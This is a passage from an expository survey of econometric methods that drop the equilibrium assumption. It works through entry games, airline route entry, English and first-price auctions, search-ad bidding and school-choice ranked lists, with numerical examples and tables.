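| 15% | at least 0.225 | 0.225 to 0.276, or at least 0.724 | 0.225 to 0.234 | 0.225 |

When *d* was known to be 0.5, the second round of reasoning halved the highest predicted frequency. In the first two rows, however, it adds nothing to what the analyst can infer. A large competition effect makes strong firms rare but marginal firms common, and marginal firms may enter together by mistake. The second round helps only in the last row, where it excludes values of *d* around 0.5. At those values, strong pairs and marginal pairs together make up only about an eighth of markets.

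Data on empty markets show more clearly that Nash equilibrium and rationalizability impose different restrictions. If both firms enter in 6.25% of markets and exactly 25% are empty, every empty market must contain two weak firms. Firms that mixed would sometimes both stay out, so under Nash equilibrium no firms can be mixing, and *d* must be 0.5. Under rationalizability, every *d* of at least 0.5 still fits the data if each firm is the only entrant equally often.

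Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer find a similar difference when they compare one round of reasoning with pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Their simulation uses normally distributed monopoly profits and a separate competition effect of 0.5 for each firm. One round gives only a lower limit on each effect, while equilibrium confines the two effects to a small region around their true values. To test a candidate value, they use linear programming to check whether some assignment of outcomes in the ambiguous markets reproduces the observed frequencies.

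Observable differences between markets can narrow the set of possible values of *d*. Suppose the analyst can pick out markets where firm 2 is almost certain to be strong, perhaps because it already has a large base nearby. If firm 1 expects its rival to avoid dominated actions, it enters these markets only when its monopoly profit is above *d*. If it enters 25% of them, *d* is 0.5. With only one round of reasoning, firm 1 might not realise that its rival will enter, and the analyst can again conclude only that *d* is at least 0.5.

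### Private information

In a second version of the game, each firm knows its own monopoly profit but not its rival's. A firm that thinks its rival will enter with probability *q* enters if its own monopoly profit is above *dq*. When *d* is 0.5, this threshold lies between 0 and 0.5, so each firm enters between 25% and 50% of the time. In the second round, each firm expects its rival's entry frequency to be in that range, so its own entry frequency narrows to between 37.5% and 43.75%, and so on. The last column of the table gives the values of *d* that fit when the analyst sees each firm enter 40% of the time.

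| Rounds of reasoning | Entry frequency when *d* = 0.5 | Values of *d* that fit 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% to 50% | at least 0.2 |
| 2 | 37.5% to 43.75% | at least 0.4 |
| 3 | 39.1% to 40.6% | 0.457 to 0.553, or at least 1.447 |
| Unlimited | 40% | 0.5, or at least 2 |
| Equilibrium | 40% | 0.5 |

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show that the predictions converge to those of equilibrium if the equilibrium is unique, but do not necessarily converge otherwise. At *d* = 0.5 there is one equilibrium, and each round narrows the range by a factor of four. When *d* is above 2 there are several equilibria, including one in which firm 1 enters whenever its monopoly profit is positive and firm 2 never enters, and another in which the roles are reversed. Under rationalizability, both firms can then enter 40% of the time, each believing that the other hardly ever enters. No equilibrium or mixture of equilibria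 across markets produces this result. An analyst who does not assume equilibrium needs some other reason to exclude very large competition effects.

From the second round on, the analyst also has to assume that firms know how their rivals' profits are distributed. The calculation is still simpler than for equilibrium, because it only updates two limits in each round and never has to find all the equilibria. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer prove that two rounds are enough to identify the competition effect exactly if some markets contain signals that make the rival's entry almost certain and others contain ones that make it almost impossible. If no parameter values fit *k* rounds of reasoning, then some firms perform fewer than *k*, provided the rest of the model is right.

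### Prices and repeated decisions

Molinari and Rosen (2007), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Games*, explain why equilibrium and rationalizability give such similar predictions in two-firm entry games. If we count firm 2's entry as −1 instead of 1, each firm wants a higher number when its rival's number is higher. Games with this property (and some technical conditions) are supermodular. By a theorem of Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, the highest and lowest rationalizable strategies in a supermodular game are pure-strategy equilibria, so if there is only one equilibrium, it is the only rationalizable outcome. For two marginal firms, the highest and lowest outcomes are the two monopolies, and joint entry and an empty market lie between them. The relabelling does not work with three or more competing firms, which is also when the two predictions differed in quantity competition.

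Price competition is often supermodular without any relabelling, since a firm usually wants to charge more when its rival does. Suppose demand for each firm's product is 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's, no price can exceed 2, and the firms have the same unit cost. The analyst knows all this except the cost, and sees both firms charge 1. If the analyst assumes equilibrium, the cost must be 0.5. If the analyst assumes only one round of reasoning, the cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and with two rounds it must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Molinari and Rosen note that the analyst can estimate demand in the usual way under any of these assumptions, because demand depends on the prices firms charge, however they chose them. The choice of assumption therefore affects only what the analyst infers about costs.

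Aguirregabiria's *Comment* (2008) extends the analysis to two periods. A firm that was previously inactive has to pay an entry cost, so entering now makes it cheaper to be active later. Firms know how they will behave in the second period but may be wrong about how their rivals will. The most pessimistic belief is that the rival is active now and will be active later if the firm enters, but inactive later if the firm stays out.

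Even one round can put a lower bound on how much a firm values future profits. Suppose a firm enters although this costs it 3 in the first period with no rival present, and the most it could gain in the second period from having entered is 4. It must then give second-period profits at least 0.75 times the weight of current ones. Aguirregabiria proves that two rounds identify all the parameters, including the discount factors, if some observable characteristic of each firm affects only its own profits and varies without limit. But he warns that an analyst who knows every parameter exactly may still be able to predict only a range for what firms would do under a new policy.

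### Can the data reveal how firms choose?

*Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives an example in which choosing the wrong assumption would lead to a harmful policy. It compares two theories of what two marginal firms do. In the first, the firms play a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the more profitable one enters. In the second, both firms fear the worst and stay out. The theories agree in all other markets. An analyst who doesn't know the competition effect can fit the same data with either theory by assuming a smaller effect under the first.

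Suppose each firm's profit when both enter follows a standard normal distribution, independent of its rival's, and entering alone adds about 0.84 to that profit. If both firms stay out whenever each would profit only by entering alone, both enter in 25% of markets and neither enters in 13%. The equilibrium theory gives the same frequencies if entering alone adds only about 0.36.

A government now offers firm 1 a subsidy of 0.44 for entering markets where firm 2 stays out. An analyst who believes the equilibrium theory predicts that the share of markets with no firm will fall from 13% to about 7.7%. If marginal firms stay out, the share instead rises to 14%, because the subsidy makes firm 1 marginal in some markets where it was weak. Firm 2 used to enter those markets because it was sure of being alone, but now it is unsure, so neither firm enters.

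Kashaev and Salcedo also show when an analyst can tell such theories apart. For each firm, the analyst must observe a characteristic, such as distance from the market, that affects only that firm's profit and takes a very wide range of values. The number of marginal pairs of firms changes with these distances, so if behaviour in each kind of market stays the same, the analyst can work out what marginal pairs do. For example, if more markets are empty than weak pairs can explain, pure-strategy equilibrium is wrong. Under these conditions, and with normally distributed shocks, the analyst can distinguish any theory stricter than rationalizability from the rationalizable alternatives.

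The crucial condition is that distance affects behaviour only through profits. This condition would fail if two marginal firms both expected the one with the nearer headquarters to enter. Kashaev and Salcedo prove that without it, even an analyst who knows every payoff cannot establish from the data that firms play Nash equilibrium, unless Nash equilibrium and rationalizability make the same predictions.

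Equilibrium is also difficult to test when firms have private information. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, prove that equilibrium can explain almost any entry frequencies if firms' private information may be correlated. Equilibrium becomes testable if the observable characteristics that affect profits are unrelated to that private information. Many applied studies go further and assume that the firms' private information is independent. This implies that, among markets with the same observable characteristics and the same equilibrium, one firm's entry should not help to predict the other's. Liu and colleagues note that data often contradict this.

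### Airlines

The best-known application of the entry game assumes that firms play an equilibrium but does not assume which one. *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) uses data on which airlines serve which routes in the United States. Its model lets each airline have a different effect on its competitors' profits. Earlier studies had often restricted such differences so that the model would predict a single number of entrants.

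Ciliberto and Tamer's method gives the last column of the table of frequencies. An outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is one of the equilibria. In the two-firm example, firm 1 must be alone in 31.25% to 37.5% of markets. The method keeps all parameter values that satisfy these inequalities, so its estimates are also sets. Ciliberto and Tamer find that large airlines such as American, Delta and United affect their rivals differently than Southwest and the low-cost carriers do, and that an airline with a larger presence at an airport has a stronger effect. They also predict that repealing the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport, would increase the number of markets served from there.

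Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that the inequalities use all the information in the model when there are two firms and pure strategies. With more firms, the inequalities may allow some parameter values that a full analysis would exclude. She adds that researchers usually assume firms know each other's profits on the grounds that the industry has settled into a long-run equilibrium.

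The airline results also depend on the assumed form of the profit functions. Kline and Tamer find that without such a form, the data reveal very little when many firms compete, even under Nash equilibrium with mixing. For instance, if some but not all of an airline's rivals served a route, the share of markets the airline would enter could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Later work on airlines relaxes other parts of the model. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2021), in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, study entry and pricing together and find that ignoring how airlines choose their routes biases estimates of how passengers respond to prices. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) lets airlines decide how much to learn about profits before they enter. It finds that low-cost carriers learn less than others, which casts some doubt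 on the assumption that everyone knows everyone's profits. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, apply a dynamic model to airline entry in the United States and find that even the best estimates of rivals' effects are very imprecise.

*Carbon Regulation and Competition in the European Airline Industry* (2026) infers the fixed costs of serving a route from airlines' decisions to enter and leave, again without assuming a unique equilibrium. Suppose an airline serves a route that earns it 5 before fixed costs and does not serve a similar one that would earn it 3. If it correctly anticipated its rivals' choices, the fixed cost is between 3 and 5. If the analyst does not assume this, the airline may have entered the first route because it expected no competitors and earnings of 8, and avoided the second because it expected several competitors and earnings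 of 1. The analyst can then conclude only that the fixed cost is between 1 and 8.

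## Bids in auctions

Without an equilibrium assumption, estimates of an airline's fixed costs were imprecise because its decision to enter depended on which competitors it expected. Expectations also matter in sealed-bid auctions, but they matter much less when people call out rising bids, since a losing bidder can see the price and respond.

### Open auctions

An English auction continues until nobody will raise the price. In Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber's standard model, the price rises continuously and each bidder holds down a button to stay in. No plan does better than letting go when the price reaches one's value for the item. In real auctions, people may raise the price by a large jump, stop well below their value because others have outbid them, or never bid at all.

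*Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) assumes only that bidders do not bid above their value and do not let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. Both assumptions exclude weakly dominated choices. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 80. Bidding 100 loses 20 if nobody responds, but loses nothing if somebody bids higher. Letting a rival win at 70 gives up a possible profit, but gives up nothing if the rival would have topped any further bid. Neither choice is strictly dominated, because each is a best response for a bidder who is certain that the rival will top any bid. An observer who excluded only strictly dominated actions could therefore infer nothing about bidders' values from the bids.

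Haile and Tamer note that in most models of English auctions, the second assumption holds if bidders avoid weakly dominated strategies. It can fail for sensible bidders if each bid takes effort, or if an online auction closes at a fixed time and a rival bids in the last second. It would also fail if bidders had agreed beforehand who should win.

Suppose two people bid for an item, their final bids are 60 and 85, and each new bid must raise the price by at least 5. The loser's value is at least 60 and at most 90, since a loser with a higher value would have preferred to bid 90. The winner's value is at least 85, and the bids set no upper limit on it.

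An analyst using the standard model infers that the loser's value is exactly 60, the price at which the loser supposedly dropped out. But in that model the winner would not have bid 85. Some analysts have therefore ignored the losing bids and assumed that the winning bid equals the second-highest value, which makes the loser's value 85.

### From bids to the distribution of values

Sellers usually want to know how values are distributed among bidders, not any one bidder's value. Let *F* be the share of bidders who value the item at 90 or less. Haile and Tamer assume that values are independent draws from one distribution, so with two bidders, both values are at most 90 with probability *F*², and the lower value is at most 90 with probability 1 − (1 − *F*)².

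Suppose an observer has records of many such auctions, and the winning bid is at most 85 in 64% of them. In these auctions, the lower value must be at most 90. So 1 − (1 − *F*)² is at least 0.64, and *F* is at least 0.4.

The upper limit holds because nobody bids above their value. The lower of two bids is therefore never above the lower of the two values, even if the person with the higher value made the lower bid. If the lower bid is at most 90 in 75% of auctions, 1 − (1 − *F*)² is at most 0.75, so *F* is at most 50%. Similarly, if the higher bid is at most 90 in 70% of auctions, *F*² is at most 0.7, so *F* is at most 84%. The observer keeps the tighter limit, so between 40% and 50% of bidders value the item at 90 or less.

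With more bidders, each position in the ranking of bids gives another upper limit on *F*. The lower limit always comes from the winning bid, because only the winner's value can exceed that bid by more than the increment.

In the standard model, the winning bid equals the second-highest value and there is no increment, so the two limits coincide. So if the standard model is right, the observer loses nothing by starting from the weaker assumptions. If the limits stay apart in a large sample, the standard model is wrong. If they cross, one of the weaker assumptions, such as the independence of values, must be wrong.

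The distance between the limits depends on how people bid. Suppose losers never bid, the increment is negligible, and the winning bid is at most 90 in 64% of auctions. If winners always bid exactly the loser's value, *F* is 40%. If they always bid their own value, *F*² is 0.64 and *F* is 80%. Both bidding patterns satisfy Haile and Tamer's assumptions and produce identical records.

Haile and Tamer also simulated auctions with six bidders, in which the auctioneer repeatedly picks a bidder at random, who must raise the bid or drop out. Treating losing bids as values gave poor estimates even without jump bids, with the true distribution outside the 90% confidence band over most of the range. Treating the winning bid as the second-highest value worked better, but also failed when bidders made jump bids a quarter of the time. Reducing the increment made the simulated auctions more like the standard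 model but made this second method less accurate, because two errors that had nearly cancelled no longer did.

### Timber auctions

Haile and Tamer applied their bounds to timber-cutting contracts that the US Forest Service auctioned in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. They selected contracts of at most a year, for which bidders had little reason to hold different information about what the timber was worth to everyone. The median winning bid was about $55,600. The median gap between the two highest bids was $309, which is small compared with the bids but typically about 15 times the minimum increment.

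Because the gaps were small, the bounds on the distribution of values are tight. The estimated effects of a tract's features are also precise. For example, an extra dollar of expected harvesting cost lowers bidders' values by 51 to 54 cents.

The Forest Service also had to set a reserve price, below which it would not sell. The best reserve is the price *p* that maximises (*p* − *c*)(1 − *F*(*p*)), where *c* is the seller's cost of giving up the timber and *F*(*p*) is the share of bidders with values of at most *p*. In the two-bidder example, suppose *c* is zero. A price of 90 gives at least 90 × 0.5, or 45. A price of 40 gives at most 40, even if every bidder's value is higher, so it cannot be the best. Haile and Tamer exclude prices in this way, assuming that profit rises to a single peak and then falls.

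The two assumptions about bidding do not determine revenue, because a jump bid can push the price up to the winner's full value. Haile and Tamer therefore add the assumption that bids come from some Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know which equilibrium, because with no minimum increment, every equilibrium that satisfies the two assumptions gives the same average revenue.

The table shows their results in 1983 dollars per thousand board feet of timber. The last two columns are for a reserve price in the middle of the range, and profit is compared with what the Forest Service actually earned.

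| Cost of letting the timber go | Range for the best reserve | Chance that nobody bids | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 to 110 | 7% to 12% | −3 to +7 |
| 40 | 75 to 110 | 11% to 18% | −1 to +8 |
| 60 | 86 to 121 | 15% to 28% | +3 to +12 |
| 80 | 98 to 126 | 28% to 46% | +7 to +15 |
| 100 | 111 to 134 | 45% to 60% | +17 to +22 |

The actual reserve averaged about $54, below the profit-maximising level at every cost in the table. A reserve of $86 would have left at most 12% of tracts without a bid, and Forest Service policy was to sell at least 85% of the timber it offered. But the agency also wanted to supply timber and look after forests, so a low reserve was not necessarily a mistake.

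The ranges for the reserve price are wide even though the bounds on values are tight, partly because profit changes little near its peak, so many prices are almost equally good. The chance of a sale is also sensitive to small differences in the distribution of values. With six bidders, about the average number, a 28% chance of no bids means that 81% of bidders have values below the reserve, and a 46% chance means that 88% do.

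### When values are not independent

Bidders at a timber auction may all see that a tract has good road access when the analyst does not, so their values tend to be high or low together. In the extreme case where both bidders always have the same value, the earlier records imply that 64% to 70% of bidders value the item at 90 or less, which is above the range of 40% to 50%.

Chesher and Rosen (2017), in *Incomplete English Auction Models with Heterogeneity*, keep the two assumptions about bidding but drop independence. They still treat the bidders as interchangeable, so *F* is the average of the probability that the lower value is at most 90 and the probability that the higher value is at most 90. Based on the records, the first probability is between 64% and 75%, and the second is at most 70%. *F* is therefore between 32% and 72.5%. Most of the precision in this example came from assuming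 independence, although equilibrium would have been the more obvious assumption to question.

For any set of possible combinations of the bidders' values, the general method computes the share of auctions in which the bids imply that the values lie in that set. A proposed distribution of values must give the set at least that much probability.

Chesher and Rosen also show that the original bounds do not use all the information in the bids, a question Haile and Tamer left open. The bounds miss some information because they restrict *F* at one price at a time. For instance, they might allow a distribution with no values between 60 and 85. But if the increment is negligible and a two-bidder auction ends with final bids of 60 and 85, the loser's value must lie in that interval, so the distribution must be wrong. The full method uses this kind of evidence too.

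### When bidders can wait

A buyer at a used-car auction may let a car go at a price they would be willing to pay because they hope to get another one cheaply later. Haile and Tamer's second assumption then fails. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (Kim, Kim and Pal, 2026) replaces it with the assumption that losers expect to gain at least as much from later auctions as they would have gained by winning the current one.

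Suppose the final bids for the first car are again 60 and 85, and the next car is worth half as much to everyone. A loser with value *v* could have bid 90 and made a profit of *v* − 90. Waiting is worth at most *v*/2, the value of getting the second car for free. So *v* − 90 is at most *v*/2, and *v* is at most 180 instead of 90. If bidding for the second car opens at 30 and the increment is still 5, the loser has to pay at least 35 for it, so the limit on *v* falls to 110.

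The analyst can do this calculation without knowing how likely the loser thought they were to win the second car, but the second car must be worth less than the first. If the two cars are equally good, the calculation gives no upper limit on the loser's value, since a buyer might have expected to get the second car for less however much they valued it. Kim and colleagues also assume that each buyer wants only one car, and that everyone agrees on the cars' relative quality, which the analyst can estimate.

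In every auction, a bid below the buyer's value still gives a lower limit on that value. An observer who can follow a buyer through the day can use the buyer's highest bid, adjusted for the quality of each car, as the lower limit. In the last auction the buyer has no later car to wait for, so Haile and Tamer's original assumption applies.

When Kim and colleagues applied the original bounds to simulated sequential auctions, the bounds crossed. They then used the new bounds on Korean wholesale car auctions and on the website Cars and Bids, which has no last auction because new cars keep arriving. They estimate that the chance to wait reduces first-period revenue by 8 to 11% in the Korean market. On Cars and Bids, increasing the number of serious bidders from 8 to 20 would raise sellers' revenue by 40 to 65%.

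### Sealed bids

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. Losers cannot respond to the winning bid, so someone who would have paid more may lose because they underestimated the competition. Haile and Tamer's second assumption therefore has no counterpart here.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000), in *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, study what rationalizability implies about bids. They assume that bidders believe every positive bid has some chance of winning, and that everyone is certain of this. A bidder then always bids less than their value, because a bid at or above it cannot earn a profit and a lower one might.

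Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each cares about expected profit. In the worst case for a bidder with value *v*, the rival bids almost its own full value. A bid of *b* then wins with a probability of about *b* and has an expected profit of (*v* − *b*)*b*. This is highest at *b* = *v*/2, so the bidder can always expect at least *v*²/4. But a bid of *b* earns at most *v* − *b*, even if it is certain to win. A rational bidder who expects the rival to bid below its own value will therefore not bid more than *v* − *v*²/4.

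Each further round limits the rival's bids to the new cap, which raises the profit a bidder can guarantee and lowers the cap again. For a bidder with a value of 0.8, the cap is 0.64 after two rounds and stops falling at about 0.62. In Nash equilibrium everyone bids half their value, so this bidder bids 0.4.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that every positive bid below the equilibrium bid is rationalizable, so there is no similar lower limit. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 who thinks the rival will bid a tenth of its own value is certain that a bid of 0.1 will win, and has no reason to bid more. The rival may bid that little because it expects even lower bids, and so on, as in the three-firm market.

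| Assumption | Highest bid if the value is 0.8 | Values consistent with a bid of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One round | just under 0.8 | above 0.4 |
| Two rounds | 0.64 | at least 0.45 |
| Unlimited rounds | 0.62 | at least 0.46 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Because the model caps what a person with a given value would bid, each bid puts a lower limit on the bidder's value. A person who bids 0.4 must have a value high enough to justify that bid, but could have any higher value and have expected weak competition. Lower limits on individual values put an upper limit on the distribution function of values, because if values are always above bids, the share of values that are at most 0.4 cannot exceed the share of bids that are at most 0.4.

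Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer's inequalities bound a bidder's valuation from below and its distribution function from above, although they write in their introduction that they can only bound the valuation from above.

A seller most needs the upper limit on values, which is missing. Without it, the seller cannot rule out that a much higher reserve price would be more profitable. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer conclude that it is not clear researchers would want to give up the equilibrium assumption in first-price auctions.

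The result also depends on bidders being able to bid any amount. Dekel and Wolinsky (2003), in *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*, restrict bids to a fixed list, such as whole dollars. They prove that, under a condition on beliefs about values and with enough bidders, only the bid just below a bidder's value survives deletion. An observer who sees a bid of $7 then knows the bidder's value to within a dollar.

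Ties help explain the difference. If everyone else bids nothing, a person who also bids nothing wins one time in *n*, where *n* is the number of bidders, while a bid of $1 always wins. With many bidders, bidding nothing is therefore a poor choice for anyone who values the item at well above $1. Similar reasoning can then rule out the next lowest bid. *On Rationalizability and Beliefs in Discrete Private-Value First-Price Auctions* (Robles and Shimoji, 2012) gives other conditions for a unique rationalizable bid, which do not always require many bidders.

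### What equilibrium adds to sealed bids

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, show that in equilibrium the bids and the number of bidders reveal the whole distribution of values. The analyst doesn't have to assume that it has a particular shape. For each bid *b*, the bidder's value is

*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*)/((*n* − 1)*g*(*b*)).

Here *G*(*b*) is the share of bids that are at most *b*, and *g*(*b*) is the density of bids at *b*. A bidder who bids slightly more pays more in the auctions they would have won anyway, but also wins a few extra auctions, each of which brings a profit of *v* − *b*. If bidders know how often each bid wins, these two effects are equal in size at the bid they choose, which gives the formula.

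When two bidders each bid half their value, bids are spread uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Then *G*(*b*)/*g*(*b*) equals *b*, so the formula gives *v* = 2*b*, and a bid of 0.4 implies a value of 0.8.

Now suppose both bidders fear strong competition and bid two thirds of their value, which is also rationalizable. Bids are still uniform, up to 0.67 instead of 0.5, so the formula still doubles every bid. It gives a value of 0.8 for someone who bids 0.4, when the true value is 0.6. Rationalizability only narrows the value to between 0.46 and 1, a range that includes 0.6.

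Risk aversion can also cause this error, even when bidders' beliefs are correct. In equilibrium, two bidders whose utility is the square root of their profit also bid two thirds of their value. The formula therefore relies on risk neutrality as well as equilibrium.

Grundl and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions*, bound bidders' values from above and below. In laboratory auctions, people usually bid more than a risk-neutral bidder who knew how the others were bidding. In one experiment, 92% of bids with three bidders and 72% with six were above this level, and nobody bid above their value. Grundl and Zhu assume that bidders outside the laboratory behave the same way. The equilibrium formula then gives an upper limit on the value instead of the exact value, and the bid itself gives the lower limit. A bid of 0.4 implies a value between 0.4 and 0.8, which includes the true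 value of 0.6. The upper limit is only as reliable as the comparison between the laboratory and the market, and even in the laboratory some bids were not above the risk-neutral level.

*Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, 2017) keeps the assumption of equilibrium but lets bidders know any amount about each other's values, and lets this vary from one auction to the next. The bids must then form a version of correlated equilibrium, so linear programming can check whether a proposed distribution of values is consistent with them. This also puts an upper limit on values, because a bidder who often loses with low bids would have gained on average by bidding more if their value were very high.

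### Search advertising

Advertisers on search engines take part in so many auctions that analysts can make a similar argument without assuming equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies auctions that run each time someone searches. The search engine adjusts each bid by a score for the advertiser and gives higher positions to higher adjusted bids. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks its ad, and it pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

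Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that advertisers learn well enough to have low regret, as in the payment model. From the records, the analyst can calculate how many clicks any other fixed bid would have brought and what they would have cost.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 4 more clicks a day for an extra $8. If a click is worth *v* dollars to the advertiser, its regret for not bidding more is 4*v* − 8 dollars a day. A lower bid would have lost 4 clicks a day and saved $5, so the regret for not bidding less is 5 − 4*v*. If neither regret can be above zero, *v* is between $1.25 and $2. If the advertiser can have up to $1 a day of regret, *v* is between $1 and $2.25.

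Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all such pairs of a value and a level of regret the "rationalizable set". Each alternative bid adds one straight boundary, so the set is convex. For some advertisers, no value is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have saved $9 instead of $5, for example, *v* would have to be at least $2.25 and at most $2. The two limits first meet when the analyst allows a regret of 50 cents a day.

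Using data from Microsoft's search engine, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value. Regret was almost zero for some of each advertiser's listings, as equilibrium would predict. It was clearly positive for most, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. The method needs little more data than one that assumes equilibrium, but the range of values depends on how much regret the analyst allows, which can't be determined from the records alone.

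This set has little to do with rationalizable actions, despite its name. As in the stag hunt, an agent can make a rationalizable choice every day and still build up regret. Suppose an advertiser always bids 10 cents because it wrongly expects weak competition, and keeps missing clicks that would have cost a dollar each. An analyst who assumes low regret will conclude that the advertiser values a click at no more than about a dollar. Rationalizability alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because the advertiser may value clicks much more and still expect its next bid to win.

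## Ranked lists in school and college admissions

In many cities and countries, applicants rank the schools they want and a central office assigns the places. Most people apply to a school or university only once or twice, so they have less chance to learn from experience than an advertiser who bids in thousands of auctions. An applicant who expects a school to reject them has little reason to list it, however much they would like to go there. So the lists may not show applicants' true preferences, which is a problem for analysts who would like to use them to predict how new admission rules would affect students.

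### Deferred acceptance

Many central offices use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In the first round, every applicant applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. In each later round, every rejected applicant applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding and again keeps the highest-ranked. The procedure stops when no school rejects anyone, and the offers become final.

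*Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) adapts an example from Alvin Roth in which three students, here called Ana, Ben and Cara, compete for three schools with one place each, here called Park, River and Hill.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's preferences | River | Park | Hill |
| Ben's preferences | Park | River | Hill |
| Cara's preferences | Park | River | Hill |
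| Park's ranking | Ana | Cara | Ben |
| River's ranking | Ben | Cara | Ana |

If all three list the schools honestly, Ana first applies to River, while Ben and Cara apply to Park. Park keeps Cara and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to River, which rejects Ana to take him. Ana applies to Park, which rejects Cara to take her. Cara then applies to River, which prefers Ben and rejects her, so she ends up at Hill.

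Ana did not harm her chances at Park by applying to River first, because Park had made no final promise to Cara. Given the other applicants' lists, a certain set of schools would take an applicant, and the procedure assigns the applicant to the one they ranked highest. If applicants can list every school at no cost, a complete and honest list therefore never gets an applicant a worse result than any other list.

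### What an undominated list reveals

Cara would still have ended up at Hill if she had listed only Hill. If she knows this, she loses nothing by leaving off Park, her favourite, and saving even a little effort is a reason to leave it off. Fack, Grenet and He (*Beyond Truth-Telling*, 2019) call this "skipping the impossible".

A limit on the length of the list can also lead an applicant to omit their favourite school. Suppose a student may list only two schools. They value a place at Park at 10, at River at 8 and at Hill at 5, and their chances of admission are 5%, 50% and 95% respectively, independently of one another. The expected value is 4.3 for listing Park and River, about 5 for Park and Hill, and about 6.4 for River and Hill, so the student does best to leave Park out.

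Listing two schools in the wrong order is weakly but not strictly dominated by listing the same schools in the true order. A student who prefers River to Hill but lists Hill first gets Hill when both schools would have taken them. Otherwise the order makes no difference, so a student who is certain that one of the two will reject them loses nothing by reversing it. As with bids in an English auction, the analyst has to exclude weakly dominated choices to learn anything.

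We can thus infer from an undominated list how the student ranks the schools on it, but almost nothing about the others. Fack and colleagues compare this inference with two alternatives. Suppose four schools, A, B, C and D, rank applicants by the same score. Their cutoffs, the lowest scores they admit, turn out to be 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. A student with a score of 0.5 lists A and then C, and gets into C.

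| Assumption | What the analyst infers |
|---|---|
| Truth-telling | A is better than C, and C is better than B and D |
| Undominated list | A is better than C |
| Stability | C is better than D |
| Stability and undominated list | A is better than C, and C is better than D |

Truth-telling means that students list their favourite schools in order and leave off only schools they like less. Stability means that every student attends the school they like best among those whose cutoffs they meet, which for the student in this example are C and D. If this student's favourite is B, but they left it off because they thought they had no chance, an analyst who assumes truth-telling will wrongly infer that they like B less than the schools they listed. Assuming stability avoids this error because it compares only C and D.

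Assuming only that students submit undominated lists leaves a wide range for the share who prefer one school to another. If 30% of students list A above C, 20% list C above A, and half omit at least one of them, the share who prefer A to C could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

### Stability and equilibrium

Stability is the assumption closest to equilibrium in this setting, because it implies that students do as well as if they had predicted the cutoffs correctly. But it restricts only where students are assigned, so it can hold even when some of their lists are dominated. In the games discussed earlier, every equilibrium action was also undominated, whereas here neither stability nor the assumption that lists are undominated implies the other.

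Equilibrium does not guarantee stability either. Suppose Cara lists only Hill. Then she gets Hill, Ana gets River and Ben gets Park, and none of the three could do better with a different list. The match is unstable because Cara prefers Park to Hill and Park ranks her above Ben. An analyst who assumed stability would wrongly infer that Cara likes Hill best. If she had applied to Park, she would have been rejected only because her application would have started a chain of rejections that ended with Ana taking the place.

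Artemov and colleagues show that copying this market many times does not remove the problem. But the problem disappears in large markets if every combination of preferences and scores can occur and each applicant has at least a small chance of listing honestly, because a single application is then unlikely to set off a long chain.

Stability can also fail when students guess wrong about the cutoffs and leave a school that would have admitted them off their lists. Cutoffs are easier to predict in a larger market. Fack and colleagues simulated equilibrium among 500 students who could list four of six schools. Only 39% of students were truthful even in the weaker sense, but almost all of them got the best school open to them. For one school with a true value of 1, the estimates that assumed truth-telling averaged −2.1, while those that assumed stability averaged 1.05. The stability estimates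 had about four times the spread because they don't use the lists.

The assumption is harder to defend if students care who their classmates will be. Cox, Fonseca and Pakzad-Hurson (2021) find evidence of such preferences in college admissions in New South Wales and conclude that the market there does not settle over time.

### High schools in Paris

Fack and colleagues apply these methods to 1,590 students who applied to the 11 public high schools of southern Paris in 2013. Students could list up to eight schools. They received 400 to 600 points for their grades, 600 for applying within their own district and 300 if their family had a low income. Paris uses a version of deferred acceptance in which schools make the offers, and in general students may gain under it by ranking a school above one they prefer. But all 11 schools ranked students by the same points, so the procedure was equivalent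 to letting students choose in order of their points, and a list that reversed a student's true order was still dominated.

Many students seem to have skipped schools they could not get into. Almost all who met the cutoff for one of the four most selective schools listed it, but the share listing it fell quickly as scores dropped below the cutoff. The pattern remained when Fack and colleagues accounted for distance and for results in a national exam that did not count towards admission. Students did not know the cutoffs when they applied, but the previous year's cutoffs were similar.

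To estimate preferences, Fack and colleagues assume that a school's value to a student depends on its distance, its general appeal, how well its pupils' results and social background match the student's own, and random variation in taste. They measure value in kilometres of travel. The first four rows of the table show how much further a typical student would travel to each school than to School 1, one of the least popular.

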